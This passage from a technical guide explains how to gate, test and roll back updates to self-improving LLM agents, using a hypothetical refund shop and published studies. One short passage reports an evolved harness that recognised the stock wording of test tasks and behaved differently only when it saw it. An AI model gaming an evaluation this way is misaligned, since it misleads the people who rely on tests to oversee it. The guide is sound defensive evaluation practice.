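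The limit on regressions tightens as the agent improves. If the current version passed 190 of the 200 tasks, fixing 30% of its failures would add only 3 successes. Four regressions among the 190 successes, or about 2%, would then make the agent worse overall.

In Cai and colleagues' basic rule, the allowance $\delta$ limits changes in either direction. If a task's pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, the improvement uses up as much of the allowance as an equal fall would. The rule also treats the whole allowance as a possible loss, so it eventually rejects every candidate. With an allowance of 5%, this happens once the agent passes about 95.2% of tasks, because even fixing every remaining failure would gain too little. An alternative rule subtracts only the losses that the evaluator measures, plus a margin for sampling error. This suits the shop better because a candidate that breaks nothing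 can still pass.

### Counting flips

In *flip counting*, the evaluator runs both versions on the same tasks and lists every fix and every regression, which an average would combine into one number.

An average can hide many changes in individual test results. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) compared versions of the harness around V-JEPA 2, a video model, on a suite of 506 tests of physical plausibility. Two revisions would have passed a gate that required accuracy not to fall, yet one changed the results of 11 tests and the other changed 214.

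AgentDevel's gate relies on flips. This is its record on the tool-use benchmark StableToolBench:

| Iteration | Decision | Fixes | Regressions | Net change | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promoted | 38 | 4 | +34 | 74% |
| 2 | Promoted | 30 | 5 | +25 | 78% |
| 3 | Rejected | 42 | 28 | +14 | 41% |
| 4 | Promoted | 25 | 3 | +22 | 81% |
| 5 | Promoted | 18 | 4 | +14 | 83% |
| 6 | Promoted | 12 | 3 | +9 | 86% |
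| 7 | Rejected | 9 | 15 | −6 | 52% |
| 8 | Promoted | 8 | 2 | +6 | 88% |
| 9 | Promoted | 6 | 2 | +4 | 90% |
| 10 | Promoted | 5 | 2 | +3 | 92% |
| 11 | Rejected | 2 | 3 | −1 | 67% |

The hit rate appears to be the share of fixes that were for the symptoms the candidate was meant to cure.

The third candidate had the most fixes and would have raised the average. But it broke 4% of the tasks that had worked, and its low hit rate suggests a broad change with effects its author hadn't planned. The gate rejected it, and the next candidate gained 22 tasks with only 3 regressions. In this case, the rejection seems to have caused only a one-round delay.

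The other two rejected candidates lowered the number of passes, so a gate based only on the average would have rejected them too. Flip counting therefore changed one decision in eleven. Zhang sets no universal threshold, and the last candidate had the same regression rate, 0.4%, as two that the gate promoted. As in Zhang's ablation, the counts cover only development tasks.

Flips are more informative in groups. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to prioritize regression tests for systems built on language models, adopts an earlier argument by Ma and colleagues that one failed test, which indicates a regression in ordinary software, may mean little with a language model, while an overall score is too coarse. The method therefore tracks *slices* of related tests. Suppose 10 of the shop's 160 successes involve gift cards and a candidate breaks 4 of them. The candidate loses only 2.5% of all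 successes but 40% of the gift-card slice, which an engineer should investigate.

### When a gain excuses a regression

A rule against any regression would be simple but would block almost every candidate. At the rate of inconsistent results assumed earlier, rerunning the unchanged agent on the 200 validation tasks would produce about 7 regressions and 7 fixes by chance. A real regression may also be worth accepting, as when a stricter fraud check delays a few honest customers but stops enough fraud to justify it.

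However, the customers who lose from a change are usually not the ones who gain, and they may have relied on the behavior that broke. Many regressions are also avoidable. AgentDevel's fourth candidate suggests that another attempt can sometimes produce substantial fixes without the regressions.

Checks that block harmful updates can also block useful ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on simulated trading tasks, where agents updated their stored skills either freely or only after passing checks for improvement and regressions. The checks halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. With or without the checks, the selection tests agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. The checks made the agents more stable mainly by reducing the number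 of accepted updates, not by selecting better ones.

The decision to accept a candidate can change once you consider how much each fix and regression matters. Suppose a candidate fixes 12 tasks and breaks 4. Each fix saves $5 of staff time on a case that the old version needlessly passed to a person, while each regression results in a $400 refund to someone who never bought the goods. The pass count rises by 8, but the fixes save $60 and the regressions cost $1,600.

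The trading experiment also shows the problem with only counting regressions. After agents learned unrelated skills, a method called SkillOpt did worse on an earlier skill in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for an agent that learned nothing. But SkillOpt's average loss in those cases was larger, at 5.6 on the benchmark's scale compared with 3.1 for the other agent.

The shop should decide which regressions are unacceptable before it sees a candidate's results, because a 6-point gain makes it tempting to dismiss a broken task as unimportant. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), a development agent records the acceptance conditions before each validation run, including whether certain protected tasks still succeed. The shop could protect tasks where a mistake would pay the wrong person or reveal another customer's address. If reruns confirm that a candidate breaks one of these, the release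 authority should reject it whatever else it fixes. For less serious regressions, a net gain can be enough to accept the candidate, but only after its author has had a chance to fix them. Cai and colleagues' condition can't replace the list of protected tasks, because it guarantees only an average.

### Building the set

Suppose the shop builds a historical set of 300 tasks, with 60 past incidents, 200 randomly chosen past successes and 40 rare but costly cases.

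Historical test sets usually start with incidents. Anthropic's guide describes 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures as a good start. Anthropic's course page also recommends turning every production incident into a permanent test, written by the team that owned the incident.

Turning an incident into a test can be difficult because rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the failure. The model may act differently, and the payment database will have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) replays a recording of the original run, running new code only at chosen steps, such as the one under repair, and using the recorded responses for the rest. For each of six recorded failures, the faulty version failed the test and the repaired version passed. But a recording is useful only while the new version makes much the same calls as the old one, so each test also counts the calls. If a candidate takes a completely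 different approach, the shop will have to restore the old records and run the whole task again.

A test set made only of incidents would have the same bias as the complaints. The random sample of successes corrects this, provided that someone confirms each outcome was right, since customers don't always report wrong ones. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If a candidate breaks 1% of the cases that used to work, a random sample of 50 successes has a 61% chance of containing none of the broken cases. With 200, the chance falls to 13%.

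The sample should include correct refusals as well as correct payments. Testing only whether a model searches the web when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's tests for web search in its chatbot also included questions that the model should answer from memory.

Even a large random sample can miss rare cases. If one request in 2,000 asks for the refund to go to a stranger's card, a sample of 200 has about a 10% chance of including one. The shop has to add such cases deliberately, and the evaluator should report them separately so that they don't distort the estimate for ordinary requests.

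The breadth of a test set matters as much as its size. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line added to the coding agent's prompt in April 2026, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions in the evaluations the team ran. After users complained about quality, the company removed individual prompt lines and tested the effects on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the line four days after release and now plans to run a broad suite for every change to that prompt.

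### Choosing which tests to rerun

Developers of ordinary software can use *regression test selection* to reduce the time it takes to run a growing test suite. A tool records which parts of the program each test uses. After a change, it reruns only the tests that use the changed parts, since the others should give the same results.

This works less well for agents. The model reads the prompt and the list of tools on every task, so a new line in the prompt or a new tool can affect any task. Even a change inside an existing tool could affect a task whose last run didn't use that tool, because the model might call it next time. The method is still useful for code that works without the model, such as the function that adds up a refund.

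The model that writes a change can't reliably choose the tests for it either. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced AHE, had GPT-5.4 predict which tasks each of its changes would fix or break. It predicted 51% of the fixes but only 11% of the regressions, compared with about 5% of regressions for random guessing. This is worrying because coding agents often break things that work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models series of requests on existing codebases, and model judges classified 37–55% of each model's first failures as regressions.

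Switching to a newer language model causes regressions too, even if the new model is better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined updates to small open models. On a set of programming problems, each old version had solved between 43 and 125, and its successor failed 10 to 17 of those. Signals such as the new model's confidence helped predict some of these failures, but no signal was best for every kind of task and every update.

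The shop should therefore run the whole historical set before each promotion and a small part of it on every candidate. Running all 300 tasks on 40 candidates would take 12,000 runs. Screening the 40 on 50 tasks each and then running the full set on the best four would take 3,200. A small screen is enough to catch the broadest failures, such as one described in *SEAGym* (2026), where a faulty change to the code that assembled an agent's messages caused errors in many tasks at once.

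The full set should also run when something outside the harness changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a compact, frozen suite when the model or provider changes, or after a major update to the documents the system reads. For the shop, those documents would include the refund policy.

### Keeping the set useful

Anthropic's guide separates *capability tests*, which cover things the agent still struggles to do, from *regression tests*, which it should pass nearly every time. Once the agent does well on a capability test, the test can "graduate" to the regression suite. The shop's gift-card tasks would start as capability tests and move to the regression suite after the release of the new tool. The two kinds of test should be scored separately, because progress on capability tests could hide a warning sign in a combined score,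 such as a fall from 99% to 96% on the regression tests.

Some tests will give inconsistent results. In the guide's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only 42% of the time. When a test appears to show a regression, the evaluator should therefore rerun it on both versions before attributing the regression to the candidate. If the cause is the test environment, such as files left over from an earlier run, the shop should fix the environment. If the agent itself is inconsistent, the task should stay in the set, because customers will experience the same inconsistency.

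Other tests will have outdated expected answers. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, a test whose expected answer is a refund on day 20 will count a correct refusal as a regression. The shop could change the expected answer, or supply the old policy as part of the task if it still wants to test how the agent applies a deadline.

Graders can also be wrong from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed several such problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

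It is hardest to decide whether to keep tasks that every version passes. They don't help the shop choose between two good candidates, but they could still catch a later regression. The shop should keep such a task if failing it would be expensive, and remove it if the product or policy no longer exists. When many tasks test nearly the same thing, the shop can run a few at every release and rotate through the rest, perhaps a tenth at a time.

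Finally, if a test set never changes, the pipeline can learn to recognize the tests. In Zhao, Zhang and Li's study, all the test-writing tasks used the same stock sentences, and one evolved harness applied its rule about test files only when it detected this wording. That could have protected the bug-fixing tasks, but the harness would have misclassified a request for tests that a user phrased differently. After the researchers reworded the tasks, they no longer saw this shortcut. The refund shop should likewise vary the wording of its old requests, hide the random sample from the author and regularly replace part of the sample.

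## Setting the bar for promotion when scores are noisy

Suppose a candidate with the gift-card tool passes 168 of the refund shop's 200 validation tasks and the current version passes 160. The shop can't tell whether the 8 extra passes reflect a real improvement until it knows how often a candidate that is no better would gain at least 8 passes by luck.

### The same agent gives different scores

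An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across repeated runs while its behavior on individual tasks changes. In Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a tutorial that uses synthetic data, average scores moved by at most 0.03 between identical runs, but the agent changed which tools it called on 11 of 40 questions. *AgentLens* (2026) reports something similar for coding. One agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its average score barely moved because gains on some scenarios cancelled losses on others.

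The largest measurement is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They combined three models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task attempts in all. For each combination, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the worst. Researchers who ran their old agent once and their new agent once could therefore report a 3-point improvement when the agent had not improved.

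Half of these runs used a *temperature* of zero, a setting that makes a model always choose its most likely next word. Their scores varied about as much as those of the other half, although this setting should in theory remove the randomness. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how a server groups requests, can change which word is most likely. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a different early step then led to a different solution. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

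Those models are fairly weak by late-2026 standards, but newer ones vary too. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, eight recent agents each attempted every task three times. The standard deviation of an agent's overall score ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. Only agents with similar scores swapped places in the ranking. A single run is therefore often enough to tell a good agent from a poor one, but a promotion gate usually has to distinguish between two versions that are nearly the same.

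### Repeated runs and paired comparison

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. *Prediction noise* comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* comes from the choice of questions.

Repeated runs reduce the first kind of noise. At the rate of inconsistent results assumed earlier, the difference between two single runs of the unchanged refund agent has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the shop runs each version five times and compares the averages, this falls to 0.8 points, but it takes 2,000 runs instead of 400. The 200 tasks may still happen to suit the candidate, however often the shop repeats them.

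A *paired comparison* reduces data noise by giving both versions the same tasks. If each version had its own sample of 200 tasks, one might get an easier sample, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 4 points. When both versions run the same 200 tasks, only the tasks where their results differ affect the score difference. If the new version fixes 12 tasks and breaks 4, the standard error is about 2 points. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the comparison is paired, so repeated runs are often a good use of the remaining budget.

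### McNemar's exact test

*McNemar's test* turns the counts of fixes and regressions into a probability. The shop ignores the 184 tasks on which the two versions had the same result, because they don't favour either. If the candidate is no better or worse than the current version, each of the other 16 tasks is equally likely to be a fix or a regression, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses is

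$$\frac{\binom{16}{12}+\binom{16}{13}+\binom{16}{14}+\binom{16}{15}+\binom{16}{16}}{2^{16}}=\frac{2517}{65{,}536}\approx 0.038.$$

This is the one-sided *p-value*. Doubling it gives the two-sided value, 0.077, which also counts results equally lopsided in the other direction.

| Fixes | Regressions | Net gain | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.038 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.108 | 0.215 |
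| 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |

The first two candidates have the same net gain, but the evidence for the second is weaker because more of its changes cancel out. With the usual limit of 0.05, the first candidate passes a one-sided test but fails a two-sided one, so the shop has to choose the test before it sees the results. A two-sided limit of 0.05 is more cautious, because a useless candidate then has at most a 2.5% chance of promotion.

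The chance that a candidate is useless depends partly on how often the author writes good candidates, so a p-value alone doesn't give that chance. The calculation also treats tasks as independent, but near-identical complaints aren't independent. *SAGE* (2026), a gate for agents that revise their own skills, uses a similar paired test but gives regressions more weight than fixes.

### False promotions and missed improvements

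A gate can promote a candidate that is no better, which is a *false promotion*, or reject one that is better, which is a *missed improvement*. The simplest gate promotes whatever scores higher. If the candidate is identical to the current version, this gate still promotes it whenever it scores higher by luck. *Masked Erosion* (2026) gives the chance of this as $(1-\pi)/2$, where $\pi$ is the chance that the two runs tie. For the refund shop that is about 45%. Applying a simplified version of Self-Harness's rule to two halves of the tasks lowers the chance, but it can still be as high as a third.

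*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the effect over many rounds. Small Qwen2.5 models revised their own prompts for school mathematics, and the gate compared versions on the same 40 problems each time. When no substantial improvement was available, the "keep it if it scored higher" rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. A check on 120 other problems found that 72–100% of these changes didn't help. Many were useless but not harmful. The largest model lost nothing despite accepting 13 of them, but the smallest lost 4.9 points.

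PACE replaces this rule with a betting game that can stop early. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on each task where the two versions' results differ. A fix multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a regression halves it. The gate promotes the candidate if the stake ever reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds however often the evaluator checks the results, whereas rerunning McNemar's test after every task would raise the chance of promoting a useless candidate by luck.

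Eight fixes in a row would end the refund shop's test at once, since the stake would reach $1.5^8\approx 26$, above the threshold of 20. Twelve fixes and 4 regressions leave a stake of 8.1, so the gate rejects the candidate unless the stake passed 20 along the way. Twenty fixes and 4 regressions leave a stake of 208, which is enough for acceptance. When ZayxShawn hid one large improvement among useless changes, PACE accepted only the improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems was just as accurate in that experiment. With a smaller improvement of 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while the simple rule gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

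On small test sets, real improvements often fail to pass. Suppose that in the long run three quarters of a candidate's flips are fixes. If it flips 16 of the shop's 200 tasks, it needs at least 13 fixes to pass the two-sided test, which will happen only 40% of the time. With 800 tasks and 64 flips, it would pass about 98% of the time. The shop should do this calculation before it begins, using the smallest improvement that matters to it, because a gate that can't detect that improvement will mostly waste the author's work.

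### A shared budget for errors

A 2.5% chance of a false promotion is acceptable for one promotion decision but too high when the pipeline makes 40 of them. If the author submits 40 useless candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.975^{40}$, or 64%.

The usual remedy is to limit the chance of any false promotion over the whole run and divide that allowance between the gates. The chance of at least one false promotion can't exceed the sum of the chances at each gate, even when later candidates depend on earlier results. With a total of 5% for 40 gates, each gets 0.125%. A candidate with 20 fixes and 4 regressions would still pass, with a p-value of 0.08%, but one with 19 fixes and 5 regressions would fail, with a p-value of 0.33%.

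A pipeline often doesn't know how many candidates it will test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the $k$-th test an allowance of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

which adds up to no more than the total budget $\delta$ however long the run lasts. With $\delta=5\%$, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Rejected candidates use up their allowance too. The pipeline has to reserve each allowance before it sees any results, and a restart must not reset the count.

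The budget assumes that each test is valid. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) notes that the error rate of McNemar's test or PACE holds only for one fixed candidate on fresh tasks. If the shop picks the best of 40 candidates and then applies the test to the same scores, the p-value will be too small. Under one of the rules the paper compares, the shop would choose the winner on half of the tasks and promote it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.

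In Wu and colleagues' learning experiment, an image classifier went through two rounds of further training, each producing a candidate that did better than the old version on the development images. In each round, the evaluator then compared the two versions on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the old version on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. In the second, the counts were 401 and 405. The candidate's 0.4-point lead on the development images had disappeared, so the gate kept the old version.

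A strict error budget shared across tests can prevent false promotions but leave the final system worse. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a loose gate made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs, while the budgeted gate made none in 2,000 runs. But the budgeted gate needed about nine times as many evaluations, and a gate that allowed 5% error per test also made no false promotions. In four other simulations, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with a false promotion from about 3.7% to 0.2%, but the final systems were worse because it also rejected more real improvements. Nearly all of the false promotions it prevented were changes with no effect. I would therefore use a shared budget where one bad release could do serious harm, and a per-test limit where a useless change is easy to reverse.

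A gate that only requires a candidate to be "not noticeably worse" can let small losses add up. Ten releases that each lose 1 point could all pass, leaving the agent 10 points worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem in updates to medical software and called it *bio-creep*. If the shop uses such a gate for cheaper or faster versions, it should also compare each candidate with a much older release.

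### The two-gate rule

McNemar's test asks whether a candidate is better but gives no guaranteed size for the improvement. Cai and colleagues, whose split of a change into gains on failed tasks and losses on successful ones appeared earlier, turned that split into a promotion rule with a guarantee. Let $\hat L$ be the measured gain from tasks the current version fails, as a share of all tasks. Let $\hat D$ be the average size of the change, in either direction, on tasks it passes, and $\hat Z$ its measured failure rate. The rule promotes a candidate only if

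$$\hat L\ge\tau,\qquad \hat D\le\delta,\qquad \tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)>0.$$

The first two conditions are the two gates, and the shop chooses their thresholds $\tau$ and $\delta$. In the third condition, each $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the shop allows for in one of the three measurements. Its left-hand side is a *margin*, the improvement that remains if every measurement was wrong in the worst direction and every permitted change on successful tasks was a loss.

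Suppose the failure rate is 20%, the allowed change is 5 points and each error is 1 point. The third condition then requires $\tau$ to be more than 0.81 × 0.06 + 0.01, or 5.86 points. If the shop sets $\tau$ at 6 points, a candidate that fixes 30% of the failures just passes the first gate. Its guaranteed improvement is only 0.14 points, although its measured improvement could be several points.

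The promotion rule guarantees that the chance of promoting a candidate whose true improvement is smaller than the margin stays below a limit set in advance. If the limits for all rounds add up to 5%, we can be 95% confident that the final agent is better than the first by at least the sum of the margins. This holds even if the rounds aren't independent, but it requires new reference data after each promotion and a stable mix of tasks.

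Measuring a single pass rate to within 1 point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tasks by the Hoeffding bound used earlier. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is 9.6 points. If all three errors were that large, $\tau$ would have to exceed 22.7 points, but a candidate that fixed every failure would gain only 20. Sharper bounds would reduce the number of tasks needed, but the shop would still need far more than 200. It would also need several runs per task, because with single runs even the unchanged agent would appear to regress on about 4% of the tasks it had passed, which is nearly the whole allowance.

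Because it subtracts the full allowance for losses, the rule eventually rejects every candidate, as noted earlier. Allowing for evaluation error lowers this ceiling. The rule can't confirm another improvement unless the agent's current expected score $J$ satisfies

$$J<1-(1-Z)\delta-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total allowance for evaluation error. With a failure rate of 0.2, an allowed change of 0.05 and a total error of 0.03, the ceiling is 1 − 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.93. The refund agent, at 0.80, is well below it. But the formula uses the agent's own failure rate, which falls as the agent improves. For an agent scored only by pass or fail, the two sides meet at about 0.924, so progress under the rule would stop there.

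An agent at the ceiling may still be able to improve, and Cai and colleagues' alternative rule, based on measured losses, can sometimes confirm the improvement. But any reliable rule needs many runs near a perfect score. In the worst case they construct, with the failure rate held fixed, the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the remaining gap to a perfect score.

Their own experiment shows how much a cautious rule can miss. A model produced 288 attempts to modify an agent for data-science programming. A related rule tested them on 48 validation tasks for each of four contexts and accepted two. On separate tasks, each run three times, 26–39% of the attempts appeared to meet the improvement target, depending on how the model had generated them. Those shares are uncertain, but further runs confirmed that one rejected change improved the score on those tasks by at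 least 5.6 points. Its measured gain from failed tasks had been 14.6 points, but the cautious lower estimate was 3.8, below the target of 5.

### Capping what the author can build

A gate can also limit how complicated a candidate may be. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that validation alone may not be enough if a system can keep enlarging the set of programs it might become. An unlimited set contains a program that fits any given finite collection of tasks, including the 40 arbitrary rules about order numbers described earlier.

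Their rule therefore has two conditions. The candidate must reduce the validation error by at least $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ covers sampling error and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. It must also belong to a fixed family of programs whose *capacity* is at most $K$. They measure capacity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples for which the family contains a program matching every possible set of yes-or-no labels. Apart from constants, the sampling error for $n$ validation tasks is

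$$\varepsilon_V\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/d)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the accepted chance of failure. This covers every program in the family at once, so the pipeline may reuse one validation set for any number of decisions. Each promotion also lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If the refund agent fails 20% of requests and $\tau$ is 2 points, there can be at most ten promotions.

The assumptions are demanding. Tasks must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the validation data must be separate from the training data. The shop has to fix the family, the cap and the thresholds before anyone sees the validation data, and the system must not be able to weaken the gate. The proof also assumes that training finds the best program available in each permitted class, and no language model is guaranteed to find it.

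Nobody has a useful way to compute the VC dimension of a prompt combined with a large model. Limiting the prompt's length gives a valid cap, because a set of $2^K$ programs has a VC dimension of at most $K$. But a 2,000-character prompt stored at 8 bits per character gives $K=16{,}000$, and the VC bound is useful only when $n$ is much larger than $K$. For the refund shop, the cap is mainly a reason to keep prompts short and reject long lists of special cases.

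### What working systems check

Existing pipelines use simpler gates. HarnessBank, whose sealed-test gains appeared earlier, applies three checks to each candidate on a random sample of training tasks:

- *Validity.* The evaluation must have run properly. If a test environment crashes, the evaluator repairs it and tries again instead of counting a failure.
- *Activation.* The change must have taken effect at least once. Each change contains a marker that the evaluator logs when the new code runs.
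- *Significance.* The evaluator runs both versions three times per task, averages the difference on each task, and divides the mean difference by its standard error. The result must be at least 1.96, which a useless candidate reaches about 2.5% of the time.

The activation check takes little effort but is easy to forget. If the refund candidate never called its new gift-card tool, the tool's output can't have caused a higher score. The check is less useful for a new line in the prompt, because that line is part of the model's input on every task.

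Luo and colleagues tested the significance check by removing it on Terminal-Bench 2. The final harness was no worse, because choosing the candidate with the best training score was enough to find the right one. But two changes with no detectable benefit, one of which had never activated, entered the archive, where later candidates could build on them. The search also ran longer. It ends when several rounds pass without progress, and without the check, lucky scores kept counting as progress, so it ran to its limit of 20 rounds instead of ending after 10.

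Huawei's *VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a model's weights and revising its harness. It tests each proposed harness revision on 53 or 58 validation tasks, depending on the benchmark, and keeps the revision only if the score rises. Of 44 proposals, 25 raised the score, 17 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. Without this check, the final test score was 4.6 points lower on questions about documents and 7.0 lower on office workflows.

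The 17 rejected proposals weren't necessarily harmful. If all 44 had been useless, a split as uneven as 25 to 17 would still be quite likely by chance (two-sided p of about 0.28). The first accepted change on the document benchmark gained just two questions out of 53. Some score changes were much larger, such as the loss of six questions from a rejected revision, and the better test scores suggest that the gate helped. But those scores come from one trained agent per method, so they don't show how much the benefit would vary across training runs. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the gate relies on noisy scores and reuses its validation set.

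### Keeping stepping stones without releasing them

A serious objection to strict gates is that they discard candidates that could have led to better agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, for example, had two low-scoring ancestors. Conversely, a real improvement can leave an agent unable to find any more, as in a case that Cai and colleagues construct.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well a coding agent's score predicts the best score among its descendants. The selection scores used by two earlier systems had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 on two benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Their own method rates an agent by the pooled passes and failures of its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so a mediocre agent with successful descendants gets a high rating. This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63,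 even after they removed the results most directly related to the score being predicted. It probably has some built-in advantage, because the search gives promising clades more descendants and so more chances of a high score.

When the system used this estimate to choose which agents to modify, its best agent scored 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is two tasks, which could easily be luck. The reduction in computing time, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, is more convincing, although part of it came from running evaluations in parallel.

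These results are a good reason to keep weak candidates in the search, but not to release them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine itself chooses which agent to modify by the record of the agent's whole family, but chooses its final agent by a cautious estimate of that agent's own pass rate. Under such an estimate, an agent that passed 50 of 60 tasks can rank above one that passed all 5 it attempted. HarnessBank likewise treats entry to its archive only as permission for further experiments.

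The refund shop can likewise keep the candidate with 12 fixes and 4 regressions in the archive, where the author can build on it, while customers continue to use the current version. If a later candidate adds a repair for expired gift cards, the evaluator should compare it with the version customers are using, not with its unreleased parent. Otherwise, the shop could release a candidate that is clearly better than its parent but worse than the current version.

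Separating the two decisions also makes a strict gate more practical. Ideas that the author tries only on the development tasks use none of the error budget. With five submissions instead of 40, a total budget of 5% allows 1% for each. To pass, a submission with 16 flips would then need at least 14 fixes, since 13 fixes and 3 regressions have a one-sided p-value of 1.06%.

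## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

A candidate that passes the gate has so far handled only old requests, in a test copy of the payment system. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its books on running large online services, explains that some defects get past good tests because a test environment never quite matches the live service and no set of tests covers every situation. The refund shop's tests might include no orders from a new product line, or its test copy of the payment system might never time out. The tests also can't show how customers would respond to a new version's questions.

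Live conditions can change abruptly too. On Christmas Eve 2011, the service that supplies Google's satellite images received 25 times its normal peak traffic because people were tracking Santa, according to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. Google also found that changes to programs and their settings trigger most of its incidents. Software teams therefore limit how many users get a new version at first and keep a quick way to return to the old one.

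### What counts as a version

A team can return to an old version only if it still has all the parts. Google recommends *reproducible builds*, in which the same source code produces the same program whenever it is built. An agent has more parts to record, or *pin*, than an ordinary program, and some can change without anyone on the team editing them.

| Part | What to pin | What can happen otherwise |
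|---|---|---|
| Language model | The exact version and its settings | The provider updates the model and the agent's behaviour changes overnight |
| Prompts | The full text, including any policy inserted into it | A rollback combines old instructions with a new refund policy |
| Tools and control code | The code, the descriptions the model reads, and the versions of outside services | A payment service renames a field that the old version needs |
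| Memory | A copy of the agent's notes at release | The old version returns but reads notes the new one wrote |
| Judge | The judge's model version, rubric and the code that reads its verdicts | The pass rate moves although the agent hasn't changed |

Pinning the versions of an agent's components lets a team restore the same agent, but not its exact behaviour, because identical runs can differ even at a temperature of zero. Pinning also works only while the provider keeps the old model available, so the team should check regularly that its previous version still runs.

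Google also recommends small, self-contained releases. If the shop releases the gift-card tool and a new language model together and failures rise, it won't know which one to remove.

### Running a canary

In a *canary release*, a small share of real traffic goes to the new version while the rest, the *control*, stays on the old one. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that automatically compares key metrics between the two groups during a release. The release process can then continue, go back to the old version or alert a person.

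In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it causes failures in only 1% of all requests. The small share of traffic also makes the fault hard to see in the overall failure rate. If the refund candidate failed 40% of its requests instead of the usual 20%, a 5% canary would raise the shop's overall failure rate from 20% to only 21%, so the shop has to monitor each version separately.

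The length of a canary depends on how small a rise in failures the shop wants to detect. With two groups of equal size, each needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

requests, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 20% to 22%, $n$ is about 6,500. The table assumes that the shop receives 1,000 requests a day.

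| New failure rate (old: 20%) | Requests per group, equal split | Days | Canary requests, 5% split | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 6,500 | 13 | 3,500 | 71 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 2–3 | 620 | 12 |
| 30% | 290 | Under 1 | 170 | 3–4 |
| 40% | 80 | Under 1 | 50 | 1 |

A 5% canary needs fewer requests of its own because the large control group gives a precise estimate of the old failure rate, but detecting a 2-point rise still takes ten weeks. The shop could give the new version 5% of traffic for a few days to catch severe faults, then half the traffic for two weeks to catch smaller ones. Google recommends stages like these, checking the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, in the first stage and less certain metrics later. It suggests no more than about a dozen metrics, because operators start to ignore a check that often raises false alarms.

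These figures assume the shop can tell which live requests failed. Unlike the logged tasks, live requests have no known right outcome, so staff would have to review at least a random sample from each version. Complaints would miss most wrongful payments, and a bank dispute may arrive weeks after the refund.

Google warns against replacing the control group with a comparison between this week's failures and last week's, because many metrics depend on when they are measured. A shop's metrics, for example, would change just after Christmas even without a new release.

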